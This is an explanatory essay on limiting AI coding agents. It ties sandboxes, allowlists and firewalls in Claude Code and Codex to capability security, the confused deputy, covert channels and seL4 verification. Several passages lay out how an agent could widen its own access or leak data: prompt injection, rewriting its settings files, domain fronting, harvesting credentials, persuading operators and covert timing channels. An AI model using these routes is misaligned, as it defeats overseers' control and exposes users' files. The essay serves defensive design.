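# Structural invariants and configurable limits for constraining AI agents

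## What separates a structural invariant from a configurable limit?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, reads that text and carries out any tool request it contains, such as running a command, opening a file or fetching a web page. The harness then returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents of this kind. They write and run software, often on a developer's own computer with access to the developer's files.

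An agent with tools can delete the wrong folder or send a private file to the wrong server, so the people who run agents put limits on them. The harness may ask a person for permission before it runs a command. It may also run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own restrictions on files and network. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation for Claude Code, the sandbox adds to the permission check because the harness judges a command from its text before it runs, while the operating system restrains the command as it runs, even if the command does more than its name suggests.

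Such limits guard against prompt injection as well as mistakes. A model receives its user's request, files and web pages all as text, and it has no reliable way to tell whose instructions count. In a prompt injection, the agent treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, so someone who comments on a web page may end up directing the tools of an agent that reads it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a manual page for Codex, warns of this risk. Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains, unless the user chooses live results or runs Codex with full access, but OpenAI advises users to distrust even the indexed results.

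A structural invariant holds because the system has no means of violating it, whereas a configurable limit depends on its settings. For example, a missing network connection is a structural invariant because the agent has no way to send a file anywhere. A list of permitted sites on a connected computer is a configurable limit because it keeps the agent from sending the file to a stranger only as long as the list stays short and correct.

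### A working definition

Many real limits fall between those two examples, so the terms need a sharper definition. The following working definition is for this comparison and does not come from the security literature.

Let θ be the full settings of a system, meaning the present value of every switch, rule and list. Let S be the set of safe states. For "no network", S contains every state in which no data has passed between the agent's environment and an outside network. Let R(θ) be the set of states the system can reach under θ, whatever the model outputs and whatever text it has read. For a set of actors A, let Θ(A) be the set of all settings they can bring about, including the present ones, since they can leave the settings unchanged.

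A safety property is structural relative to A if R(θ) lies inside S for every θ in Θ(A), so nothing those actors can choose makes an unsafe state reachable. The property is configurable relative to A if R(θ) lies inside S for some θ in Θ(A) but not all. If no available setting keeps the system safe, the actors have no limit to configure.

The words "relative to A" matter because the same constraint can be structural for one party and configurable for another. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company runs Codex internally. A requirements file allows only two modes, one that is read-only and one that confines writing to the workspace, so an employee cannot select the mode without a sandbox. If neither the employee nor the agent can edit the requirements file, the sandbox is structural relative to both of them. An administrator can permit the missing mode by changing one line,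 so the sandbox is configurable relative to the administrator.

Adding actors to A can only enlarge Θ(A), so a property that is structural relative to a group is also structural relative to each member. But a property can be structural relative to each member without being structural relative to the group. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a standard reference for security design, recommends locks that need two keys held by different people, so that one mistake or betrayal does not open them. Such a lock is structural relative to either keyholder alone but configurable relative to the pair.

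R(θ) covers what can happen, regardless of how often, so a measure that only makes leaks rare does not count as a limit. R(θ) also describes the system as built, including its bugs. If a flaw in a sandbox makes an unsafe state reachable without any change to the settings, the property was never structural, even if its designers believed it was. Every structural claim therefore depends on a trusted computing base, the parts of the system that must work correctly for the property to hold. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly worried that close attention to mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat could create false confidence in the system as a whole.

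### Three tests

Nobody can list every setting of a real computer, but three questions mostly distinguish a structural invariant from a configurable limit: who can change the limit, by what action, and can the running agent take that action?

Checking who can change a limit also requires checking who can change that permission. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with an imagined user, O'Hara, and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read the file, one must check O'Hara's present access, whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that record, and so on upwards.

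An agent in Claude Code can quickly end up in O'Hara's position. Claude Code keeps its settings in ordinary files, some of them in the project folder where the agent works. A command that could edit those files could grant itself permissions, so Anthropic has the sandbox refuse writes to them, even in otherwise writable folders. Rules that permit writing don't lift this protection, but turning off file isolation does. A command that runs without a prompt can then rewrite the settings and widen its own access on the next run. The file isolation setting therefore also determines whether a network limit is structural relative to the agent. OpenAI similarly keeps Codex's configuration folder inside the workspace read-only.

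Whether the agent can take the action sometimes depends on settings and on someone else's approval. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to retry it outside the sandbox. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without approval. In manual mode, a person must approve it unless an existing rule already allows the command, and in auto mode, a separate classifier model judges it. A user or an administrator can also disable the retry, in which case the harness ignores the request. When a person must approve the retry, the agent can only request it, and the protection this provides depends on how carefully that person reads prompts.

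### "No network", from a sentence to a missing cable

The same intention, that an agent should have no network, can take at least five forms.

The weakest constraint is a sentence in the prompt, such as "do not use the network." Whoever writes the prompt can change it. Anyone whose text the agent later reads can, in effect, change it too, because the original instruction has no special authority over an injected one. The agent can also break the rule without changing anything, because the network tool still works and the model only has to request it. No wording makes the unsafe state unreachable, so under the strict definition the sentence is not even a configurable limit. It may well lower the rate of unwanted connections, which makes it worth including but not enough to rely on.

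An allowlist, a list of the only permitted destinations, is the standard configurable limit. In Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox checks each requested hostname against the list. The list starts empty, so commands have no network access unless exceptions are made. When a command needs a new host in manual mode, Claude Code asks the user, who can allow the host for the session or permanently. In auto mode, the model lists the hosts a command needs, and if a classifier approves them, they are opened for that command only. The agent can therefore initiate the expansion of its own access, unless someone has locked the list. The list can also fail without being changed. Anthropic warns that the proxy relies on the hostname the client supplies and by default does not inspect encrypted traffic. Code in the sandbox may therefore name a permitted host and reach a different one behind it, a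 technique known as domain fronting. Broad entries such as github.com can let data out even without domain fronting.

A firewall outside the sandbox drops traffic regardless of which program sent it. Changing its rules requires an administrator's login, which the agent doesn't have, so a firewall that blocks everything is structural relative to the agent and configurable relative to the administrator. But the O'Hara question still applies. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, including credential files. If one of those files contains the firewall's password or key, and the firewall accepts logins from the sandbox, the agent can log in and change the rules. A firewall with exceptions has the same problems as an allowlist. OpenAI supplies an example container for Codex with a firewall script that permits chosen destinations. It calls the script a starting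 point and advises users to add protection against DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the IP address that a permitted domain name points to.

The next case is an environment with no network device, and Claude Code comes close to this on Linux. It runs a sandboxed command in a separate network namespace, a private copy of the system's networking that has no connection to the user's network. Most database drivers and plain ssh fail even when their destination is on the allowlist, because they try to connect directly and no route exists. The only way out is a relay to the proxy, and the allowlist governs what passes through it. Without the relay, the command would have no network access, whatever the allowlist contained. On macOS, the operating system instead blocks direct connections by rule, which gives much the same protection, but only as long as the rule is in place.

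Whoever starts a command can undo the missing network device by starting the command somewhere else. The namespace itself may have nothing to adjust, but the decision to use it is a setting, and the retry outside the sandbox lets the agent take part in that decision. A command without a network device may also be able to work through a program that has one, using a local channel between the two. For example, Anthropic notes that access to the control socket of Docker, a program that runs containers, effectively gives access to the host machine.

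A machine with no cable attached and no radio is at the bottom. (A laptop with Wi-Fi switched off in a menu does not qualify, because a setting can turn the radio back on.) Only a person on site can change this, by plugging something in or carrying out a drive. The agent can do neither, though it might persuade someone who can. If persuasion counts as one of the agent's actions, the analysis has to include the people around the machine, however the hardware is arranged. Full disconnection is also less practical, because most agents reach their model over a network and a disconnected machine must run the model itself.

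Once a firewall enforces the limit, the agent can no longer change it unless it gets the login or persuades the administrator. The steps below the firewall mostly protect against administrator mistakes and bugs in the firewall, which is a large piece of software in the trusted computing base. Leaving out the network cable avoids such bugs because a missing cable runs no code. Each step down also prevents some useful work, starting with installing software packages from the internet.

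### The reference monitor and the principles of 1975

Security engineers made a similar distinction for human users half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run any program. An agent influenced by a prompt injection closely fits that description.

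The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised kinds of reference. The checking mechanism has to meet three requirements. It must be tamperproof. It must always run, with no group of programs exempt. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check did not always run. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism did not help, because the operating system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many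 to analyse. As for tampering, several penetration exercises had already succeeded.

A sentence in a prompt fails every part of the same standard. Other text can override it, no separate check runs when the model requests a tool, and nobody can completely analyse the neural network that has to follow it. Claude Code's sandbox resists tampering much better but covers only shell commands. The agent's file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and local tool servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic recommends running the whole process in a container or virtual machine when a single boundary has to cover everything.

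Anderson also explained why testing cannot replace these requirements. A team of friendly attackers that breaks in has found a flaw, but if it fails, the security of the system is still unknown. The concept also assumes reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned experience of this kind into eight design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary use never exercises improper access paths, so finding them requires line-by-line inspection, which is feasible only for a small design. Least privilege gives each program and user only the rights needed for the job, which limits the damage from an error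 and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong.

The principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser, the chairman of Anderson's panel, applies most directly to settings. A system should refuse access unless it has been explicitly permitted, because mistakes are then easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. An empty allowlist follows this principle, but another default in Claude Code goes against it. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, commands run without one unless someone has set the program to exit instead. The agent's work then continues much as before, so the failure can go unnoticed.

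### Hydra and the case for adjustable policy

The reference monitor combines the two kinds of limit. Its check is meant to be unavoidable, but the list it consults changes whenever a user joins or a file appears. Designers have to decide how much to fix and how much to leave to the list. The classic argument for leaving a great deal to the list comes from Hydra, an operating system kernel that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s for a machine of up to sixteen linked minicomputers.

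Hydra's designers separated mechanism from policy. A mechanism is something the kernel can do, such as switching between programs or checking a right, and a policy is a rule for when and for whom the kernel does it. Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974), in *HYDRA*, blamed the failure to separate the two for much of the difficulty of adapting existing systems, and wanted the designers of the software above the kernel to make the complex decisions. Levin and colleagues made the fullest case for the separation in 1975, with scheduling, memory paging and protection as their examples. The one policy they left in the kernel settled conflicting requests for physical resources, only as far as fairness required.

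Cohen and Jefferson explain in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* that the kernel has no rule about whether the creator of a file may later withdraw someone's access. It provides one mechanism that permits withdrawal and another, freezing, that prevents it, and users build the rule they want. Wulf and colleagues wrote in the 1974 paper that "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy," and they accepted that a system built on Hydra may be more or less secure depending on the policies people write for it. The security of a harness with many settings likewise depends on how its users configure it.

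Yet Hydra also had structural invariants. In *HYDRA/C.mmp*, a book about the system, Wulf (1981) calls the separation a compromise. The designers had to assume that any user's program contained bugs and might be malicious, so they denied policy programs direct access to the hardware and kept them from monopolising any resource. Calling an outside program for every scheduling decision would also have been too slow, so the kernel ran a fixed scheduling scheme and let policy programs set its parameters, such as a process's priority and its share of time. User programs also could not forge capabilities, the tokens that name a resource and give the right to use it. In terms of the definition, the designers tried to choose the space of settings so that no θ available to one user could wreck another user's work, and they allowed any setting within that space.

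The argument for adjustability is strongest when nobody yet knows what users will need. Hydra's designers were in this position, since they expected to discover the right facilities for a new kind of machine only through experience. Needs are similarly unclear for much of the work that people give to agents. The argument is weaker when the harm is already known and no legitimate task requires it.

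Freezing could provide some of both, because it lets a user make a choice that later choices cannot undo. Claude Code's credential rules do this to a limited extent. Any settings file can include an entry that denies sandboxed commands access to a password file. No other settings file can cancel that entry, although whoever controls the file containing it can still delete it.

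## How does capability-based security remove an action instead of forbidding it?

If a rule denies an agent access to a password file, the agent can still request the file by name, and some part of the system has to recognise the name and refuse. In a pure capability system, programs can name a resource only with a capability, the kind of unforgeable token that Hydra used. A program without the token for the password file therefore cannot request the file.

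### Lists and tokens

Most operating systems protect files with access-control lists, which record the accounts that may read or change each file. When a program asks for a file by name, the system checks whether the list gives the program's account access. The program does not present a credential or choose which of its rights to use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this kind of power ambient authority and compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up to it.

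The word "capability" entered computing in 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in a design for an operating system that could run several people's programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of such systems, the design used capabilities as a single solution to sharing, protection, debugging and the naming of objects. The operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read it but not write to it. The program refers to the object by its position in the list. If the list has five entries, asking for entry 9 returns an error, and no number the program can produce refers to another user's file.

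Access rights can be shown in a table with a row for each program, a column for each resource, and the program's rights in each cell. An access-control list stores one column, and a list of capabilities stores one row. Miller and colleagues call it a myth that the two systems are therefore equivalent. The table shows rights at a single moment, so it leaves out the rules by which they change. It also leaves out how programs name resources. With access-control lists, a program gets a file's name separately from any right to the file.

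Access-control lists and capability systems also differ in how finely they divide access. An access-control list has to identify its users in advance. Running programs come and go too quickly to be listed, so in practice the lists contain accounts, and every program a person starts has all of that person's access. In a capability system, each running program has its own tokens.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates both approaches with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two names to the copying program, which opens the files itself. Because the user could type any names, the program needs access to every file the user can reach. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes the program two file descriptors, which are references to the open files. The program needs no other access to make the copy. An ordinary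 Unix system still gives it all of the user's access, so the second command shows how little access copying requires but doesn't take away the rest.

### The confused deputy

In about 1977, at Tymshare, which sold computer time, Norm Hardy saw what can go wrong when names and rights are passed separately. He tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), with inessential details changed.

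Tymshare had installed a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL.

Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file, (SYSX)BILL, and supplied it. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, and its licence allowed this. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records, and the company lost them.

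The user had no right to the billing file and never opened it. The compiler had access only as a side effect of the arrangement for statistics. The check passed because it compared the requested name with everything the compiler was allowed to do, and the request did not show whether the compiler was acting for the user or for Tymshare. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it worked for two parties, with authority from each, and could not keep the two sets of authority apart.

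Hardy describes problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler could block writes outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could block writes to SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with legitimate access might want output there. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and each new one would require another change to the compiler.

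Tymshare then added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. Some programs needed more than two, and the system had to protect more than files. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

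With capabilities, the compiler holds a token for the statistics file and for nothing else in SYSX. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a token for the output file. The compiler writes statistics with its own token and debugging output with the user's. A user without a token for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it, because the user has no token to pass and the compiler no longer opens files by name. Since each write uses a specific token, the operating system does not have to work out whose authority applies.

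A badly written compiler could still use the wrong token. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries all its tokens until one works can become a confused deputy again, so a program has to keep track of what each token is for. This is a serious problem for an AI agent that holds tokens for a private file and a public web form, each for a legitimate task. An attacker can leak the file without forging a token if an injected instruction gets the agent to copy it into the form. Capabilities prevent the attacker from expanding the agent's access, but the model still chooses how to use the access it has.

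### What one program can ever reach

Tokens would be little use if they could spread without control. Miller and colleagues describe the object-capability model, which fits nearly all the capability systems that people have built, including Hydra. Every program, file and device is an object, and a capability is a reference to an object. Objects affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold. An object can get a reference in four ways:

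- Initial conditions: it has the reference when the system starts.
- Parenthood: it creates a new object and receives the only reference to it.
- Endowment: its creator gives it some of the creator's own references at birth.
- Introduction: another object, which holds references to both, sends it a reference in a message.

After the start, every new connection depends on an existing one. Miller and Shapiro put this as "only connectivity begets connectivity." In the following small system, an arrow means that one object holds a reference to another:

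```
Editor ────► Formatter ────► Fonts
   │
   └───────► Draft

Mailer ────► Network
   │
   └───────► Address book
```

At the start, the formatter can use only the fonts. The editor holds references to both the formatter and the draft, so it can send the formatter a reference to the draft or to the editor itself. The formatter can create new objects, but it can give them only references it already has. If everything in the upper group cooperates, the formatter may eventually reach all of that group. It can never reach the network, because nothing in the upper group can exchange a message with anything in the lower one.

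This conclusion does not depend on the formatter's code, so it holds even if the formatter has bugs, was written by an attacker, or contains a language model compromised by a prompt injection. By the earlier definition, the formatter's lack of network access is structural relative to all the programs in the upper group. It is configurable relative to an administrator who can end it by adding an arrow between the groups.

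The argument depends on the rules having no exceptions. Miller and Shapiro give C++ as a language that breaks them, because a program can turn an ordinary number into a reference. Java also breaks them, because its static variables let objects interact without holding references to each other. The kernel or language that enforces the rules is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

### Deciding whether a right can leak

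Other protection systems do not allow such a short argument. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could examine any protection system and tell whether a right might leak. Their model has a table of rights, called an access matrix, and a set of commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a fixed series of steps that can add or delete rights and create or destroy programs or files. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read it. The starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that lacked it. The analyst removes trusted owners from the table before applying this test, because an owner who may give a right away makes the answer trivially "unsafe".

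Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. They showed that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each cell of the tape becomes a program in the matrix, and each program "owns" the next, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the program holds over itself. The program at the head's position also holds a right over itself that represents the machine's current state. For each possible move of the machine, a command deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. When the head runs off the end of the tape, a command creates another program.

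The matrix then leaks the right that represents the machine's final state exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can determine whether an arbitrary matrix of this kind will leak that right. Harrison and colleagues also found that the question can be undecidable even for a single fixed set of commands.

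The question becomes decidable if every command performs just one step. A shortest leaking sequence then has at most g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1 steps, where g is the number of kinds of right, |S| is the number of programs at the start, and |O| is the number of programs and files together. For two programs, three files and four kinds of right, the bound is 73. But a one-step command cannot both create a file and record its owner, so few real systems qualify. Harrison and colleagues also argued that the problem for one-step systems is NP-complete, which makes a fast general method very unlikely. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected an error in part of that proof. Banning the creation of new programs and files also makes safety decidable, though probably only in exponential time.

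Harrison and colleagues warned against reading too much into the undecidability result, which leaves open whether an algorithm exists for a particular system. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread it. The take-grant model shows how much a restriction can help. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes the model as a graph whose arrows carry rights, including two special rights called "take" and "grant". The graph can change in only four ways. A program with the take right over another object can take any right that object holds. A program with the grant right over an object can give it any right the program holds. Programs can also create new objects and remove their own rights.

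In a graph that contains only active programs, one program can acquire a right if some program already holds it and a chain of take or grant arrows, each pointing in either direction, connects the two. Suppose program A has the grant right over program C, and C can use a printer. A cannot take the printer right from C, but it can create a new object D, keep the take and grant rights over it, and give C the grant right over D. C then grants its printer right to D, and A takes the right from D.

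Checking for a connecting chain takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Lipton and Snyder published this result for active programs in 1977, and their work with Jones covered graphs that also contain passive objects such as files. Snyder later extended the analysis to theft, in which a program gains a right even though no original holder grants it. An active program can steal a right if it can acquire the take right over some holder of that right.

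Both models let rights change and allow an unlimited number of new objects, but they differ in how freely a designer can write the rules for changing rights. A system with programmable rules may have no general test for leaks, while a system with a few fixed rules can have a quick one.

### Testing the phrase "impossible delegation"

In an object-capability system, a designer can prevent one program from passing its access to another by withholding the means of exchange. Security writers often call passing access delegation, but here it is called transfer of authority, because delegation means handing over a task. The editor can send the formatter a token only if the editor already holds a reference to the formatter. Without that reference or an indirect path, the transfer cannot happen. Miller and colleagues give this reply to critics of capabilities, who have long claimed that such transfers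 cannot be controlled. They quote a 1997 paper by Wallach and others, which called it a fundamental flaw that two programs able to exchange references can share their access without the system's involvement.

The harder case is two programs that need to communicate. The system can restrict their channel to plain data, so that no token passes through it. But Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is direct access to a resource, from authority, which also includes the effects a program can cause through others. If only the first program has permission to read the password file, it can send copies of the text to the second. The second program then has the authority to read the file without having permission, because the first acts as its proxy.

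"Impossible delegation" therefore overstates what a system achieves by only stopping tokens from moving. If a data channel connects two programs, the one holding a token can still choose to use it on the other's behalf, to much the same effect as handing it over. Even over a one-way channel, a holder that can send data can share whatever it reads, and a holder that can receive data can carry out writes or network requests for the sender. Preventing both requires that the programs have no channel between them. The same applies to AI agents that exchange text, including a subagent that reports to the agent that started it.

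Preventing a program from passing on its token still has some value, even if the program can act as a proxy. Other programs then have access only while the proxy forwards their requests. The proxy can refuse individual requests, and cutting it off also cuts off the programs that rely on it. Capability systems deliberately use these properties.

### Narrowing and withdrawing access

Attenuation means passing on a narrower right than the one held. Dennis and Van Horn's design already had an instruction that let one program give another the right to run a segment of code but not to read or change it. In the object-capability model, a narrower right is a reference to an intermediary that passes on only some messages. The editor could give the formatter a reference to a small object that answers requests to read the draft and ignores requests to change it. The intermediary is a program, so it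 can apply almost any rule.

An intermediary also makes it possible to withdraw access, which critics had declared infeasible for capabilities. The method dates from a 1974 thesis by David Redell. The editor creates a forwarder that relays every message to the draft, gives the formatter a reference to the forwarder instead of the draft, and keeps a switch. When the editor uses the switch, the forwarder drops its reference to the draft. The formatter still holds its reference to the forwarder but can no longer use it to reach the draft, and neither can any program it shared the reference with. KeyKOS and EROS, two capability-based operating systems, cached these indirect connections to keep them fast.

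The forwarder combines the two kinds of limit. The editor can use its switch to cut off access to the draft, so that access is configurable for the editor. After that, the formatter cannot reconnect, provided that no other path leads to the draft and the draft never gives out a direct reference to itself. The switch cannot erase anything the formatter has already copied.

However, intermediaries make audits harder. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal by Karger and Herbert to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised object. The formatter would not appear on the list for the draft, because its permission is for the forwarder. The officer has to know what intermediaries such as the forwarder do to learn who can affect the draft.

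A token passed between computers that share no kernel has to be data protected by cryptography. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let any holder narrow a token's permissions but not widen them. The issuer has a secret key K and computes a tag t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). HMAC is a keyed function that is easy to compute with the key but impractical to reverse. To add a condition c₁, such as "read only", a holder computes t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁) and passes on the identifier, the condition and t₁, but not t₀. The recipient can add another condition in the same way. Removing c₁ would require t₀, which the recipient cannot work out from t₁. When someone uses the token, the issuer recomputes the chain from K and checks that the request meets every condition.

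Unlike a kernel-guarded token, a macaroon is a string, so anyone who sees it can send a copy through any channel that carries data. Miller and colleagues note that capability systems that represent tokens as plain strings need extra measures to control their spread. A language model with such a token in its context could write it into a message or a web request. Conditions on the token, such as an early expiry time, limit the damage but do not prevent the copying.

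### Confinement and covert channels

Controlling tokens is easier than controlling information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Some leaks are obvious. The program could store the data and return it when the owner next calls the program, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message.

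KeyKOS closed these direct routes with a mechanism called a factory. Miller and Shapiro explain a simplified version with a calculator program. The vendor puts the calculator's code in a factory that holds only data and no references to the outside world. The customer has to trust the factory mechanism but not the calculator. Each time the customer uses the factory, it creates a new calculator with only the references the customer supplies, so the calculator has no path back to the vendor. A factory cannot isolate a calculator already running on the vendor's website in this way, because the customer cannot tell what connections it has.

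In 1984 Earl Boebert argued that a pure capability system could not stop secrets from reaching people with a lower clearance. In his example, a low-level program has a token for writing to a low-level file and stores the token in that file. A high-level program, which may read the file, picks up the token and uses it to write secrets there. Miller and colleagues answer that the attack works only if tokens can travel wherever data can. KeyKOS and EROS control the two separately, so a program may be able to read a file's data but not its tokens. Shapiro and Weber proved in 2000 that systems with this separation can enforce confinement. Their proof concerns a model of the design, while the later capability kernel seL4 is known for a proof about its actual code.

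These results cover only references and messages, and Miller and Shapiro set covert channels aside. Lampson describes several subtler ways to leak information. A program can hide a few bits in the bill for its services. If the system lets only one program open a file at a time, a program can also send a bit by holding the file open or leaving it closed, and another program can read the bit by trying to open the file. With two more files for timing, the two programs can transmit a stream of bits. A program can even vary how much it computes and uses the disk, while another detects the changes in the machine's speed. The data rate may be very low, but a suitable code makes the transmission reliable as long as the effect on the machine is not zero.

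Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He rejects it as impractical because it rules out even calls to the operating system. Leaks through file locks are easier to prevent, because the system can give the confined program its own copy of a file it is reading if someone else wants to write to that file. To prevent leaks through the bill and the load on the machine, Lampson proposes that the customer fix in advance what an observer will see. The operating system would then enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Since this can be inefficient, a customer may prefer to cap the rate of leakage. Lampson doubts that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

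A capability graph can therefore show that a token will never reach an outsider, but information still might. If an agent has valuable secrets, its security also depends on which programs share its processor and disk, not just on the references it holds.

### Capsicum and ordinary Unix programs

KeyKOS and EROS were complete operating systems, so using them meant giving up most existing software. Hardy thought capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, because some systems that added them to traditional protection got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. In a mailing-list discussion of *Capability Myths Demolished*, Gutmann (2015) objected that a paper can demolish any myth if it chooses its examples carefully and proposes theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. His objection does not affect the argument from the graph, but it is fair to ask whether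 any design that requires new software would work in practice.

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to add capabilities to Unix, the mixture that Hardy had warned about. The system extends FreeBSD, keeping the familiar programming interfaces and representing capabilities as file descriptors with restricted rights. It also adds a "capability mode" in which a process can no longer look up files by name in the shared file system. The process can use only the descriptors it already holds or receives from another process, and it cannot leave the mode. Capability mode thus gives a program like `cat` only the access it needs, whereas ordinary Unix gives it all of the user's access.

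Watson and colleagues adapted several core FreeBSD utilities and Google's Chromium browser to use Capsicum. They wanted to make it easier to divide a large program into separately confined parts, so that a flaw in one part exposes only what that part can reach. They thought existing access controls supported this poorly. Jonathan Anderson (2017) explains in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* that this matters to ordinary users because traditional Unix protects users from one another, but people now also want to share a single contact or let someone manage a single calendar.

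Capsicum requires developers to change their programs, and any program they leave unchanged keeps its ambient authority. A program must either open everything it needs before it enters capability mode or rely on a helper outside that mode to open files later. The helper then belongs to the trusted computing base, and if it opens every file whose name it receives, it becomes a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler. Capsicum therefore suits programs whose required files are known at the start, such as a tool that reads one file and writes another. Coding agents are harder to fit into this model because much of their work is finding out which files they need.

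## What can be proved about a system before it runs?

The formatter in the earlier diagram cannot reach the network unless a bug in the kernel breaks the rules for passing references. As Anderson noted, tests can find such bugs but cannot show that none remain. The alternative is to prove from the code, before the system runs, that it cannot reach an unsafe state.

Developers can make such a proof easier by planning for it from the start. In correct-by-construction design, they state a property first and then take only steps that preserve it, from the outline to the code. The finished system needs no separate check for that property because every step preserved it.

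### A data type without the forbidden state

A record of a network connection gives a small example. Many programs would store two fields, one for whether the connection is open and one for its socket, the handle through which the program sends data:

```
record Connection:
    is_open: true or false
    socket:  Socket or nothing

function send(c: Connection, data):
    if c.is_open is false or c.socket is nothing:
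        stop with an error
    write data to c.socket
```

The two fields allow four combinations, and two of them make no sense: an open connection without a socket, and a closed connection with one. A function that checks only the socket could send data over a connection that the rest of the program treats as closed. The check in `send` prevents this, but every function that uses the socket needs a similar check, and a programmer may forget one.

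A different type removes the problem:

```
type Connection:
    either Closed
    or     Open(socket: Socket)

function send(c: Open, data):
    write data to c.socket
```

A closed connection now has no socket field and an open one always has a socket, so the program cannot represent the two senseless combinations. Code must still check that a connection is open before calling `send`, but the compiler rejects the program if this check is missing.

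The guarantee is narrow. The program's record may still show an open connection after the computer at the other end loses power. In many programming languages, one part of a program can also keep an old copy of the open connection after another part has closed it. Rust's compiler can prevent this second problem because it tracks which part of the program owns each value.

### Refinement and the seL4 kernel

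The seL4 project applied correct-by-construction methods to a whole operating system kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to a few basic functions, and it controls access with capabilities. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed to be the first machine-checked proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel follows its specification.

The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each system call does, but not how the kernel does it. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code adds optimisations for speed. The team proved that each lower level refines the one above it, meaning that it does nothing the higher level does not allow.

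A refinement proof starts with a choice of which lower-level states s correspond to which higher-level states σ, written s ~ σ. The proof must show that whenever s ~ σ and the lower level can move from s to s′, the higher level can move from σ to some σ′ with s′ ~ σ′. If the starting states also correspond, repeating this argument at each step shows that every run of the lower level matches a run of the higher one. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. A reader can therefore find out whether a system call can corrupt another program's memory by studying the abstract specification, which is about a third as long as the C code in the same notation. Some security properties do not carry over this way. Secrecy, for example, needed its own proof because it compares what an observer sees in different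 runs.

The proof holds even if programs running on the kernel make arbitrary changes to any state they can access, so it covers buggy and malicious programs.

Much of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, facts that every kernel operation must preserve, such as that a reference to a thread always leads to a thread. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, the whole proof took 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. It required about 20 person-years, 9 for reusable tools and methods and 11 for the seL4 proof itself. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. The team also had to keep the kernel simple. The kernel used a single processor core, ran with interrupts mostly off, and left device drivers to ordinary programs.

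In return, verification uncovered 144 defects in the implementation, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and a port to another type of processor.

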